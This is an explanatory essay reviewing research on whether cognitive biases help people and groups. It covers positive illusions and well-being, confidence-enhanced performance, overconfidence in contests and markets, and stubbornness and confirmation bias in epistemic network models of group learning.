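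Chen's model fits some evidence that the original model does not. Chen cites studies in which people were too pessimistic about hard tasks and too optimistic about easy ones. In a 1996 experiment by James Shepperd and colleagues, students were optimistic about their exam scores a month before the exam but became pessimistic as the day of the results approached. Chen's model also explains the reluctant patient better, because people in the model want early news when they are confident and prefer not to know when they lack confidence.

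Fear of being wrong about how the world works can also offset optimism. Kasa (2012), in *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations*, imagines a person who works towards a target and hopes that luck will take them part of the way. Suppose the target is 10 and an unbiased person would put in 5 units of effort. With a moderate penalty for bad decisions, someone who enjoys optimism does best to believe that luck will contribute 2, so they put in only 4 units. If they also distrust their own model and so guard against bad luck, and this fear is exactly as strong as the hope, they go back to 5. Kasa acknowledges that an exact balance is a special case.

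The small loss from bad decisions therefore does not by itself show that optimism helps. Whether it helps a particular person also depends on how long they have to enjoy the expectation and how badly they take disappointment. The argument is most convincing for hopes that the person can enjoy for years and that no single event will dash.

### Do people with positive illusions feel better?

Psychologists had linked flattering beliefs to happiness long before economists modelled them. In *Illusion and Well-Being* (1988), Taylor and Brown reviewed evidence that most people think too well of themselves, exaggerate their control over events and are unrealistically optimistic. They argued that these "positive illusions" support mental health, including the ability to be happy and to care about others. Many earlier psychologists had thought that mental health required an accurate view of oneself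 and the world.

In *Do Positive Illusions Foster Mental-Health*, Colvin and Block (1994) concluded that neither the argument nor the evidence supported the claim. Taylor and Brown replied in *Positive Illusions and Well Being Revisited* (1994) that their model had grown out of research with cancer patients and made sense of many puzzling findings. They also cited Colvin and Block's own estimate that about 250 studies had used the model, though that number is evidence of its influence rather than its accuracy.

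Much of the later dispute is about who rates people's happiness. People who exaggerate their talents may also exaggerate how happy they are, which would produce a correlation even if the illusions didn't make them happier. *Self-Enhancement and Psychological Adjustment* (Dufner, Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) combined results from 299 samples totaling 126,916 people. It defined self-enhancement as an unrealistically positive view of oneself, and measured adjustment by life satisfaction, good and bad moods, and depression.

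| How researchers measured the outcome | Studies | Correlation with self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|
| People rated their own adjustment | 237 | 0.18 |
| Other people rated their adjustment | 29 | 0.12 |
| Strangers rated them on social qualities | 22 | 0.11 |
| People who already knew them rated them on social qualities | 30 | −0.04 (not significant) |

These correlations are small. If both scores follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.18 means that about 56 in 100 people with above-average self-enhancement also have above-average adjustment, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated. When other people do the rating, the correlation is 0.12 and the figure falls to about 54. Self-enhancers make a slightly better first impression, but this advantage does not last.

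Dufner and colleagues excluded three studies from the second row because their method was flawed. Researchers measured self-enhancement by subtracting other people's ratings of a person from the person's own rating. Outside raters, who in two of the studies were mental health experts, also judged the person's adjustment. Someone who makes a poor impression on others will then score high on self-enhancement and low on adjustment. These studies found a correlation of −0.17, which probably results from the way self-enhancement was calculated.

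In ten studies that followed people over time, self-enhancement predicted later adjustment, with a standardised coefficient of 0.14, after the researchers controlled for initial adjustment. This makes it less likely that the link exists only because happy people come to think well of themselves, but a third factor, such as a run of success, could still raise both.

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack is more sceptical on his blog, Replication Index. He argues that many of the studies with outside raters used questionnaires on socially desirable answers, which partly measure real differences in personality, and that others relied on strangers' first impressions. In two groups that met repeatedly, the correlation fell from about 0.35 at first to −0.11 in one and −0.22 in the other. He also criticises a study by Taylor and colleagues (2003), which reported that self-enhancers had better mental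 health. Only 55 of its 92 participants had a rating from a friend, and those ratings showed no significant link with self-enhancement.

Schimmack and Hyunji Kim collected ratings from 458 families, each made up of a student and both parents. They estimated how much each person overrated themselves in general, and compared this with the part of the person's well-being that all three family members agreed on. They found no significant relationship between the two, although the same bias was clearly related to how happy people said they were. The result makes it harder to argue that positive illusions improve people's lives in ways their families would notice, though family members may miss private feelings and a small benefit could have gone undetected.

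### Does the benefit come from the error?

People who think highly of their own intelligence may be overestimating it, or they may be right. In *Is accurate, positive, or inflated self-perception most advantageous for psychological adjustment?*, Humberg, Dufner and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the effect of a high opinion of oneself from the effect of an inflated one. Across five studies, 2,823 people rated their own reasoning ability or vocabulary and were also tested on it.

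If inflation itself were beneficial, then among people with equally high opinions of themselves, those with less ability would be better adjusted. For most measures of adjustment, the data better fit the alternative that only the high opinion matters, whatever the person's ability. Inflation had an effect on a few measures, and there was little support for the idea that accuracy or slight exaggeration is best. A study by Joyce He and Stéphane Côté used a similar method and reached a less definite result. According to The Varsity's *Self insight is not as important as your teachers have said* (2019), the study supported none of the five hypotheses it tested, though some patterns suggested a possible benefit from inflation.

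Humberg and colleagues' finding is compatible with Brunnermeier and Parker's model, in which pleasure comes from what a person believes, whether or not it is true. A talented person can enjoy a high opinion of their ability without any bias, while a less talented person has to be wrong to hold the same opinion, though the pleasure still comes from the opinion and not from the error. These studies test only part of the model, because they measure people's opinions of themselves instead of their hopes for a particular event, and they do not measure the harm done by the resulting decisions. A closer test would raise the expectations of randomly chosen people, then track their mood while they waited, the choices they made and how they felt after the result.

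### Are depressed people more realistic?

The theory of depressive realism, which holds that depressed people see themselves more accurately than others do, seemed to support Taylor and Brown's view. It began with a 1979 study by Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson, in which students pressed a button and judged how much control they had over a light. Depressed students judged their control more accurately, while the others tended to overestimate it.

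Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, repeated the test with two new samples and found no sign that people with more depressive symptoms were more realistic. In the first sample, of 248 people recruited online, those with more symptoms overestimated their control more. In the second, of students, symptoms did not predict any particular bias. HealthDay reports that depression also had no effect on overconfidence when participants estimated their scores on an intelligence test.

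The psychologist Brian Nosek questioned whether this was a direct replication of the 1979 study, according to InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic*. The new results are still a reason not to use depressive realism as evidence for positive illusions. Even if the theory had held up, it would have been weak evidence, because greater accuracy might be an effect of depression and not a cause of it.

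### The best candidate for a useful false belief

Ryan McKay and the philosopher Daniel Dennett emphasise in *The Evolution of Misbelief* (2009) that happiness and biological success are different things. They looked for false beliefs that evolution has favoured for their own effects. They excluded beliefs caused by a breakdown in the mind, side effects of some other useful trait, and cautious behaviour that needs no false belief.

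McKay and Dennett rejected most candidates. They compared the false beliefs of a cautious mind to a smoke detector's false alarms, each of which is a nuisance even though the detector may be the best one available. They found no direct evidence for the popular theory that people deceive themselves to deceive others. In one preliminary study, people who scored high on self-deception seemed, if anything, less trustworthy to others. McKay and Dennett also rejected the placebo effect, in which people improve after a sham treatment. If the body saves its strength until help arrives, as the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests, a sham treatment tricks a system that evolved to respond to real help.

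That left positive illusions, some of which concern other people. In one study, 95% of participants rated their partner above average on qualities such as intelligence and warmth, and in another, 86% of parents rated their child as having more good qualities than the average child. McKay and Dennett suggest that such beliefs help couples stay together and parents care for their children. This is plausible, but a high rating of one's partner could result from love rather than sustain it.

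McKay and Dennett's more direct evidence is about survival. A 1994 study by Geoffrey Reed and colleagues followed gay men diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, at a time when few patients lived long. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months sooner than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, number of symptoms and how healthy the men said they were. McKay and Dennett suggest that hopeful beliefs may limit the harm that long-lasting stress does to the body.

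The study did not assign beliefs at random, so some men may have accepted death because they could tell they were sicker than their recorded symptoms suggested. Evidence on physical health has also remained thin. It was still unclear whether self-enhancement was linked to better physical health when Sedikides (2022) prepared the first meta-analysis of the subject in *Self enhancement and physical health*. Positive illusions may be the best candidate McKay and Dennett found, but partly because the others were so weak.

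McKay and Dennett argue that evolution would favour a tendency to form certain encouraging beliefs without good grounds, and that some of these beliefs will turn out to be correct. They do not think the beliefs help because they are false. A parent who believes their child is brilliant, for example, may take better care of the child whether or not the belief is true.

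## Confidence that changes what people do

An encouraging belief can also affect an outcome without changing any decision. A nervous speaker may give a worse talk than a calm one who planned to say the same things. The theorem in favour of unbiased updating doesn't cover such cases. Confidence can change how rivals and listeners behave too. An employer may gain from an employee's overconfidence even if the employee does not.

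### When confidence improves performance

In *Confidence-Enhanced Performance*, Compte and Postlewaite (2004) model a lawyer who decides which cases to take. A win is worth 1 and a loss 0. Each case has a cost c, such as the routine work the lawyer gives up, and the lawyer accepts any case whose chance of success seems to be at least c. But the true chance depends partly on nerves, and the lawyer performs better in court when wins make up a larger share of the cases the lawyer remembers.

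The bias is in how the lawyer remembers. Every win counts, but the lawyer dismisses a loss as a fluke with probability γ and leaves it out of the tally. If the true win rate is ρ, the remembered win rate settles in the long run at

ρ / (ρ + (1 − γ)(1 − ρ))

The lawyer takes this figure at face value when judging the next case.

Suppose that a lawyer who remembers a win rate of φ wins with probability 0.4 + 0.2φ, and c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If the lawyer's memory is accurate, the win rate settles at 0.5, because 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5.

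| Losses dismissed | Remembered win rate | True win rate | Average gain per case offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 28% | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.132 |
| 43% | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.133 |
| 68% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.128 |
| 85% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.117 |

The lawyer's average gain is highest when he dismisses 43% of losses, which raises it by about 7%. As in the betting example, a little optimism does almost no harm, because a slightly rosy memory adds only a few slightly bad cases while improving his performance in every case. Compte and Postlewaite prove that some bias of this kind increases the long-run gain whenever confidence improves performance at all. The bias helps the lawyer even though he has no other fault for it to offset, unlike the student whose overconfidence made up for weak will.

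The benefit comes from feeling confident, not from misjudging the odds. A lawyer who felt as confident as someone with a remembered win rate of 0.67, but knew that the true chance was 0.53, would turn down the bad cases and gain 0.142. Compte and Postlewaite accept that the overestimate itself "has no instrumental value" in their main model. They reply that confidence and the overestimate may be hard to separate, because a lawyer who stops to work out the true odds may remember the forgotten losses and become nervous again. If performance depends directly on how likely the lawyer thinks a win is, the overestimate itself is useful. The case for a biased belief therefore depends on whether people can feel more confident than their own estimate of the odds justifies.

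### Beliefs that make themselves true

Now suppose another lawyer suffers much more from nerves, and wins 70% of cases when expecting to win more than half of them but only 30% otherwise. Expecting to win 70% is correct for this lawyer, and so is expecting to win 30%. The lawyer is much better off with the higher expectation, but it isn't a bias, because a lawyer who holds it does win 70% of cases. Compte and Postlewaite's basic model rules out this possibility by assuming that a rise in confidence always raises the chance of success by a smaller amount.

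In the table, only a small part of the lawyer's optimism is self-fulfilling. Raising the remembered win rate from 0.50 to 0.67 raises the true rate by 0.03, and the remaining 0.13 is error.

A false belief can also survive because it stops people from collecting the evidence against it. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba (2021) gives the example of an investor who is too pessimistic about the stock market to buy shares. Nothing that happens to this investor contradicts the pessimism, whereas an extreme optimist buys shares and gradually learns how the market really performs. Ba also shows that people who overrate themselves can blame poor results on something else, such as a teammate, which makes overconfidence more likely to last than underconfidence. These results explain why some false beliefs persist, but they don't show that the beliefs do any good, since the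 pessimist still misses out on the market's returns.

### How much optimism helps

Compte and Postlewaite cite several experiments in which people's state of mind affected their performance. In a 1995 study by Claude Steele and Joshua Aronson, for example, black students did worse on difficult verbal questions when the researchers described the test as a measure of ability than when they described it as a study of how people solve problems. The result suggests that anxiety can harm performance, but it doesn't show that overrating oneself improves it.

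Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, tested the benefit more directly. They first asked participants what other people should believe about their chance of success. Participants thought people should know the true figure when making decisions based on it, but should be optimistic when they needed motivation to work hard. This is close to what would be best for the lawyer, who should be accurate when choosing cases and confident in court.

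Tenney and colleagues then gave people a short practice test, followed by false feedback that a computer had chosen at random. For the tests of maths and of guessing strangers' ages, the researchers told one group to expect 70% of the answers right and the other to expect 30%. For a third task, finding the character Waldo in 12 crowded pictures, they told people that their skill was high or low. Other participants, who knew that the groups were random, predicted how each group would do.

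| Task | Optimistic group's score | Pessimistic group's score | Predicted scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 42.7% | 39.4% | 60.7% and 46.5% |
| Maths, online | 45.3% | 44.0% | 67.3% and 54.9% |
| Maths, in person | 54.4% | 54.0% | 75.6% and 46.7% |
| Maths, online with a control group | 38.4% | 45.0% | 64.7% and 50.1% |
| Waldos found, out of 12 | 5.6 | 5.3 | 8.1 and 6.1 |

The optimistic group never did significantly better, although the predictors expected a large advantage every time. In the maths test with a control group, the pessimists did better, but the difference was no longer significant once Tenney and colleagues adjusted for practice test scores. A new set of predictors still expected a gap of 14 percentage points in the age-guessing task after being told exactly how well each group had expected to do, so the original predictors' mistake was not just overestimating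 how much the feedback would raise people's hopes.

Optimism made people try for longer. The optimists spent 15.0 minutes looking for Waldo and the pessimists 12.4. The optimists searched for about a fifth longer but found only about 5% more Waldos, a difference that could easily be chance. Tenney and colleagues cite a similar 1990 study in which a researcher led some students to feel more capable at a word task. Those students completed more problems but did not get more of them right.

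These experiments can't rule out a small benefit. The results of the first online maths test are consistent with anything from a loss of about 5 points to a gain of about 7, but not with the 12-point gain that people predicted. Feedback in that test raised expectations by 22 points and scores by 1.3, or about 0.06 points for each point of expectation, compared with 0.2 for the lawyer in the earlier example. If the lawyer's figure were also 0.06, and the true win rate with an accurate memory were still 0.5, the best win rate to remember would be 0.53, and this bias would increase the average gain by only 0.4%.

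A few minutes of maths at a computer is also unlike a career in court, where confidence builds over years and nerves matter more. Tenney and colleagues say it would be reckless to assume optimism never helps, since it may lead people to attempt things they then succeed at. They suspect people overrate its effect because confident people often do well in everyday life, though many of them are confident because they have good reason to expect success.

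### Contests with a rival

Overconfidence might also help people win things from others. Johnson and Fowler (2009), in *The Evolution of Overconfidence*, imagine two animals that want the same prize, worth r. Each can claim it or yield. If only one claims it, that animal gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one gets the prize.

Apart from any bias, each animal knows its own strength but misjudges its rival's. In the simplest version, it is equally likely to judge its rival too strong or too weak by a fixed amount ε. It adds a bias k to its own strength, where a positive k is overconfidence, and claims the prize if it then thinks it is the stronger animal. Natural selection favours the value of k that brings the highest average payoff, which depends on the size of the prize relative to the cost of a fight.

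| Prize divided by cost (r/c) | Populations that can last |
|---|---|
| Above 3/2 | Everyone is overconfident, with k = ε |
| Between 1/3 and 3/2 | A mixture of overconfident and underconfident animals, or only unbiased ones if errors are small enough |
| Below 1/3 | Everyone is underconfident, or a mixture of very underconfident and unbiased animals |

When errors follow a bell curve instead, overconfidence takes over if r/c is above about 0.7, and underconfidence takes over if it is below. Unbiased animals can last only if r/c is exactly at this threshold. The threshold falls further when fights harm the winner less, reaching 0.45 if the winner loses only a fifth as much as the loser. An animal that claims every prize does worse than a moderately overconfident one, which avoids the fights it is sure to lose.

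A bias can spread in this way without making anyone better off. If the prize is worth 2, fighting reduces an animal's payoff by 1, and ε is one standard deviation of the difference in strength between two animals, the simplest version of the model gives these average payoffs.

| | Against an unbiased rival | Against an overconfident rival |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased animal | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Overconfident animal | 0.85 | 0.52 |

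Overconfidence is the better choice against either kind of rival, so it spreads, and everyone ends up with 0.52 instead of 0.66.

The "unbiased" animal in this table has correct beliefs on average but a poor way of using them. It claims the prize only if it thinks it would win a fight, however valuable the prize and however harmless the fight. Now consider an animal that does weigh these things. Everyone else is overconfident, and its rival looks slightly stronger, by less than ε. Johnson and Fowler treat the four possible combinations of errors as equally likely. If both animals have overrated each other, the rival yields and the claimant gets r. If the claimant has overrated a rival who underrates it, they fight, the claimant wins, and it gets r − c. In the other two combinations, the claimant has underrated its rival and loses c in a fight. The average payoff from claiming is therefore

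r/2 − 3c/4

This is positive when r/c is above 3/2, which is exactly when overconfidence takes over. (Johnson and Fowler's appendix has r/4 in place of r/2 here, which would put the threshold at 3 and contradict their main result.) An unbiased animal that weighs the payoffs will also claim the prize then, even though its rival has an even chance of being stronger. More generally, it must do at least as well as the overconfident animal against the same rivals, because animals in this model can't see how confident others are.

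Johnson and Fowler recognise that the two ways of deciding can lead to the same behaviour. They suggest that overconfidence may have evolved because it is simpler than working out the payoffs. Like the false belief that corrected a fixed rule for fleeing from snakes, this shortcut works only while the harms involved stay roughly the same. If fights become more harmful, an animal that weighs the payoffs will back down, while an overconfident one will keep fighting. Johnson and Fowler warn that a bias that was useful to our ancestors may be harmful in modern wars. Marshall and colleagues argue that this kind of explanation still lacks crucial elements.

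### Overconfidence that a rival can see

*The coevolution of overconfidence and bluffing in the resource competition game* (Li, Szolnoki and colleagues, 2016) models animals that can also bluff by appearing stronger than they are. Bluffing gives them a clear but risky advantage, whereas overconfidence can harm the overconfident animal. So it matters whether confidence affects only one's own choices or also what the rival does.

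In *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, Kyle and Wang (1997) model two traders with private information. An overconfident trader can earn more than an unbiased rival, and more than the same trader would earn without the bias. Kyle and Wang explain that overconfidence works as a commitment, as it would in a market with two competing producers, so the gain depends on how the rival responds.

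For example, in a simple market of that kind, two factories make the same product at no cost, and the price is 12 minus their total output. If both managers are unbiased, each makes 4 units and earns 16. Now suppose one manager overestimates demand and thinks the price will be 15 minus total output.

| | First factory earns | Second factory earns |
|---|---|---|
| Both managers are unbiased | 16 | 16 |
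| The first is overconfident, and the second knows it | 18 | 9 |
| The first is overconfident, and the second does not know it | 13.75 | 10 |
| Both are overconfident, and both know it | 10 | 10 |

A rival who knows the manager is overconfident expects the manager's factory to produce a lot, and cuts their own output from 4 units to 3. The overconfident manager then makes 6 units and earns 18. If the rival doesn't know, they keep making 4 units, and the overconfident manager produces too much. Secret overconfidence is therefore harmful here, whereas in Johnson and Fowler's contest the benefit didn't depend on anyone noticing it.

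An unbiased manager can't get the same result by promising to make 6 units. If the rival believed the promise and cut back to 3, the manager would do better to break it and make 4.5, so the rival has no reason to believe it. But a binding contract to deliver 6 units would work just as well as a false belief, because the benefit comes from being unable to back down.

The owners of the second factory would also hire an overconfident manager, because 10 is better than 9. Both factories then earn less than they did with unbiased managers, though their customers get more of the product at a lower price. Similarly, in Kyle and Wang's model, two investment funds both hire overconfident managers for some parameter values, although both would be better off if neither did.

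### Persuading others

People also read confidence as a sign of ability. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others, because someone who believes an exaggeration doesn't have to lie about it. The theory lacked direct evidence when McKay and Dennett reviewed it in 2009, and economists have since tested it.

In an experiment reported in *Deception and self-deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019), participants took an intelligence test. Everyone except a control group then learned that they could earn money by persuading other participants, who acted as employers, that they had done well. Before anyone met an employer, both groups privately estimated their chance of being among the top two scorers in their group. To get these estimates, the experimenters asked what chance of winning a prize would be as attractive as winning the same prize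 for a top-two score, and set the rewards so that honest answers paid best.

Participants who expected to persuade someone were more overconfident than the control group, even in these private answers. In an early version of the article, Schwardmann and van der Weele put the difference at 50%. They also gave participants partly random feedback to raise or lower their confidence. Those whose confidence rose were more persuasive when they met the employers face to face.

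Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) also found that participants overestimated their performance more when they expected to persuade others. When participants could look for information about how they had done, they searched in a way that tended to produce flattering answers, which may explain the overestimation. The resulting confidence made them more persuasive.

This is better evidence for a useful bias than the contest model provides, because the experimenters measured beliefs directly and the extra confidence brought a benefit. But the experiments show that confidence persuades people, and confidence doesn't have to be mistaken. An unbiased person who received encouraging feedback would also become more confident, and a person who had done well could be just as persuasive with an accurate belief. The bias helps people who did badly and can't convincingly fake confidence. It also harms the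 employer, who picks the wrong person, and its benefit may shrink once employers have learned to check.

### Why an employer might want an overconfident employee

An employer who knows that an employee is overconfident may still prefer that employee to an unbiased one. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, studies when this happens. In the study, the employee is overconfident about their information, not their ability.

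An employee sees some private information, called a signal, and makes a decision for the firm. The firm wants the decision to match the facts, but the employee wants something else. Espitia defines the conflict of interest as the difference between what the two would want if they knew all the facts. The firm can't see the signal, but it can choose among candidates who would interpret it differently. The candidates agree on how common each state of affairs and each signal is, and disagree only about how much a signal reveals.

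In one of Espitia's examples, a manager sets a subordinate's reward and dislikes giving low ones. Suppose good and bad work are equally common, and the manager's impression of the work is right 80% of the time. The firm wants a reward of 10 for good work and 0 for bad work. The manager agrees about good work but would give 2 for bad work.

| | Reward after a bad impression | Reward after a good impression |
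|---|---|---|
| What the firm would choose | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Well-calibrated manager | 3.6 | 8.4 |
| Manager who thinks impressions are right 87.5% of the time | 3.0 | 9.0 |

The well-calibrated manager, who knows that impressions are right 80% of the time, gives 1.6 too much after a bad impression and 0.4 too much after a good one. The overconfident manager gives 1 too much in both cases. Both managers give 1 too much on average, but the firm's loss grows with the square of the error, so uneven errors are worse for it. Its average loss from this generosity is 1.36 with the well-calibrated manager and 1.00 with the overconfident one.

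Espitia proves that a well-calibrated employee is best if and only if the expected conflict of interest is the same after every signal. A manager who wanted to give exactly 1 too much for all work, good or bad, should therefore be well calibrated. When there are two possible states and two signals, overconfidence is best if the employee wants to respond less strongly to the facts than the firm wants, and underconfidence is best if the employee wants to respond more strongly. With more states and signals, the same rule holds as long as the conflict doesn't vary too much between signals.

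Espitia illustrates useful underconfidence with the risk manager of a nuclear power plant, who agrees with the director about serious dangers but would relax too much when the danger seems low. Suppose the director wants a safety level of 10 when the danger is high and 4 when it is low, while the manager wants 10 and 0. If high and low danger are equally common and warnings are right 80% of the time, the director should choose a manager who thinks the warnings are right only 68% of the time.

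The overconfidence in the reward example benefits the firm but not the manager. It lowers the firm's loss by 0.36 and raises the manager's loss, measured in the same way but by the manager's own standards, by 0.36. The firm would do better still with a well-calibrated manager who shared its aims, since it would then lose nothing to generosity. Espitia suggests that firms might use overconfidence to offset an employee's attachment to the status quo, which would be another case of one fault making up for another.

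Pay can partly substitute for overconfidence. In Espitia's model, the firm can offer the manager a payment for choosing a reward closer to the one it wants. In this example, the best payments cut the firm's average loss, including the payments themselves, to 0.68 with the well-calibrated manager and 0.50 with the overconfident one. A firm that can use payments therefore does better with a well-calibrated manager than a firm without them does with an overconfident one. Espitia's argument is theoretical and doesn't show that firms choose managers this way. To do so, a firm would need to know both how a candidate's aims differ from its own and how much the candidate trusts weak evidence.

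### Hiring someone with more doubts

Espitia's employee already has the information, but many experts have to find it. When they do, Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues (2022) argue in *Optimally Biased Expertise*, it can be better to hire someone less certain than oneself. In their example, a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Both want the right policy, but only the minister has to do the work of investigating. An undecided minister has much more to gain from investigating than one who is already 80% sure which policy is right.

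In the full model, ministers can also choose what to investigate, and a minister who leans towards one policy looks mainly for evidence that would settle whether that policy is right. Suppose investigating takes enough effort that ministers stop once they are 90% sure either way. The president thinks there is an 80% chance that policy A is right.

| Minister's starting probability for A | Chooses A when A is right | Chooses B when B is right | Chance of the right policy, in the president's view |
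|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 98% | 56% | 90% |
| 0.67 | 96% | 79% | 92% |
| 0.50 | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The president thinks A is more likely to be right than B. A minister who fully shares that view too often misses that B is right. An undecided minister investigates more but, from the president's point of view, chooses B too readily. The president's best choice is a minister who also leans toward A, but less strongly.

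If the president's 80% is correct, this minister has a useful cognitive bias. But the bias is towards doubt, and it helps only because the minister would otherwise do too little work. Ilinov and colleagues prove that the president could do equally well with a minister who also starts from 80% but has slightly different preferences, such as some extra satisfaction from choosing B.

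## Biased individuals in accurate groups

A group may gain from its members' biases, much as a president can gain from a minister's excessive doubt. The claim is that a group of biased people may be more likely to find the truth than a group facing the same problem whose members update without bias, because the biased people try more options or defend more views. This may hold even when the bias would make each of them less likely to find the truth alone.

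Suppose a village of 50 people has an untried path to market, with a 10% chance of being a shortcut. If it is a shortcut, it will save each villager 100 minutes over the summer. If it is a dead end, whoever tries it will lose 60 minutes. On average, trying the path loses 44 minutes for the person who goes but gains 446 minutes for the village as a whole. A villager who thinks only of their own time will stay on the old path if they are unbiased, but will try the new one if they wrongly put the chance of a shortcut at 40%. The whole village then learns whether the path is a shortcut.

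### Why a group can settle too early

The philosopher Kevin Zollman developed an influential model of this problem in 2010. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, explain it with doctors who can choose between two drugs. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that looks better and shares the results with certain colleagues. A doctor's belief about a drug consists of two counts, α for successes and β for failures, which give an estimated success rate of α/(α + β). The counts start at random values between 0 and 4 and grow as results come in. One drug works about 50% of the time, and the other's success rate is 0.1 percentage points lower.

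Each doctor in the model tests only the drug they think is better, so once every doctor has abandoned a drug, the group gets no more evidence about it. If all the doctors share their results, an unlucky run of results can turn the whole group against the better drug. If they form a ring, in which each doctor hears only from two neighbours, most of them don't see the misleading results and may keep testing the better drug. Rings take longer to agree than fully connected groups, but they agree on the better drug more often.

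Stubborn starting beliefs can also keep the better drug in use after an unlucky result. Suppose two doctors put the better drug's success rate at 0.50 and the other's at 0.49. One starts as if they had seen 2 successes and 2 failures with the better drug, and the other as if they had seen 3,500 of each. Both then learn of an unlucky batch in which the better drug had 470 successes in 1,000. The first doctor's estimate falls to 0.470, so this doctor switches. The second doctor's estimate is still 0.496, so they keep prescribing the drug and producing evidence about it.

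Stubbornness and sparse communication work badly together. As Zollman made the starting beliefs more stubborn, the fully connected groups became more accurate and the rings less accurate, until the connected groups were ahead. Stubborn doctors need a lot of evidence to change their minds, and doctors in a ring see little of it, so more of the rings still disagreed after 10,000 rounds. Disagreement helps only if it lasts long enough for the group to test both options and then ends. Zollman called this "transient diversity". *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that many things that help teams, including personal inertia and noisy messages, work by increasing it.

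Copying success can reduce the diversity of a group's ideas. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (2026) simulated scientific communities in which agents could adopt theories that seemed to be doing better than their own. When agents strongly preferred such theories, their theories' predictions were about a quarter as varied as when the preference was weak.

Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. In 1954, a large study by Eddy Palmer found no bacteria living in the human stomach, and most researchers abandoned the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. The theory was largely right, but it was not accepted for another three decades. More stubborn researchers might have shortened the delay, though philosophers dispute whether the wide circulation of Palmer's study caused it.

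Of the two remedies, only stubbornness could be a useful cognitive bias. A doctor in a ring has less evidence, but may believe exactly what that evidence supports. The connected group goes wrong because its doctors always prescribe whichever drug currently looks best, not because their beliefs are unbiased. An unbiased doctor who cared enough about future patients would sometimes test the other drug. Stubbornness compensates for this flaw in how the doctors choose drugs, much as a false belief about snakes can compensate for a fixed rule about when to flee.

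### How hard the problem has to be

Rosenstock and colleagues tested how far the advantage of sparse communication extends. They mainly used an earlier version of the model, in which doctors know that the old drug works half the time and must find out whether the new one is slightly better or slightly worse. They ran at least 10,000 simulations for each setting.

When ten doctors each treated 1,000 patients per round, rings were less than 2 percentage points more accurate than connected groups if the new drug worked 51% of the time. The advantage disappeared if the drug worked 52.5% of the time or more, and it shrank as groups or batches of patients became larger. All these changes make the better drug easier to identify, so nearly every group finds it, leaving little room for improvement.

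The advantage therefore appears mainly when the options are almost equally good, and choosing the wrong one then does the least harm. In simulations with 100 doctors and drugs whose success rates differed by 0.1 percentage points, connected groups chose the better drug 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Rings chose it every time but took 1,977 rounds. The rings' extra accuracy would add less than one successful treatment per 100,000 patients, before counting any harm from the delay.

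In a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, members sometimes try the option they think is worse. When they do this often enough, connected groups outperform rings, because members don't need isolation to keep exploring. Rosenstock and colleagues prefer remedies that still let everyone see all the data, such as making researchers more exploratory or more stubborn, or requiring more evidence for a conclusion. But they mention some experimental support for sparse communication from a 2008 study by Winter Mason and colleagues, in which less connected groups of people seemed to do better on difficult searches.

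### Confirmation bias in a group of learners

Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, use a similar model to study a more familiar bias. Members always learn from their own results, but they may ignore other people's. When a member receives a report, they work out its probability given their current beliefs, λ, and accept it with probability

λᵗ

The number t sets the strength of the bias. If t is 0, members accept every report. As t rises, they become less likely to accept reports, especially surprising ones.

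The table applies this formula to a member who has seen 5,000 successes in 10,000 trials of an option and then hears about another 1,000 trials.

| Reported successes | λ | Chance of accepting if t = 0.25 | If t = 0.5 | If t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.024 | 39% | 16% | 6% |
| 460 | 0.0013 | 19% | 4% | 0.7% |

A biased member is more likely to accept the result they expect, but usually ignores even that result, because any exact number of successes out of 1,000 is improbable. Some of the benefit may therefore come from using less of the shared evidence, as in Zollman's rings, rather than from favouring agreeable evidence. Comparing these groups with groups that ignore the same proportion of reports at random would separate the two effects.

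Gabriel and O'Connor simulated 1,000 groups for each setting, again with options that differed by 0.1 percentage points. Groups settled on the better option more often as t increased, up to the highest value tested, 0.75. The bias also makes members slower to give up the worse option for a while, but as long as they keep testing both, the evidence eventually favours the better one. A group gets stuck on the worse option when everyone abandons the better one, and resistance to bad news makes this less likely.

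The improvement takes time. All the unbiased groups reached agreement within 10,000 rounds, while a few of the biased groups with t = 0.75 still had not after 30,000. Gabriel and O'Connor note that a group that needs a decent answer quickly may be better off without the bias.

In another version of the model, members reject every report whose probability falls below a cut-off. Some groups then split permanently, because members who prefer the worse option never accept the evidence that could change their minds. The most important factor in these models is whether members always have some chance of accepting contrary evidence. Zollman reached a similar conclusion with another model, in which biased scientists did better than unbiased ones, but small changes in their social structure could make the community's performance abysmal.

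Stubbornness has no such benefit for someone learning alone. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, model people who change a belief only after hearing contrary information several times, and prove that these people can identify the truth in fewer situations than unbiased people can. For example, someone who ignores every fact until they have heard it twice learns nothing from a source that mentions each fact once. This disadvantage disappears if the source keeps repeating everything.

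### Groups that learn from rewards

*Moderate confirmation bias enhances decision-making in groups of reinforcement-learning agents* (Bergerot, Barfuss and Romanczuk, 2024) studies groups whose members learn more from outcomes that confirm their choices. Each member repeatedly chooses between two options that give a reward of +1 or −1, and learns with this bias from their own and everyone else's outcomes.

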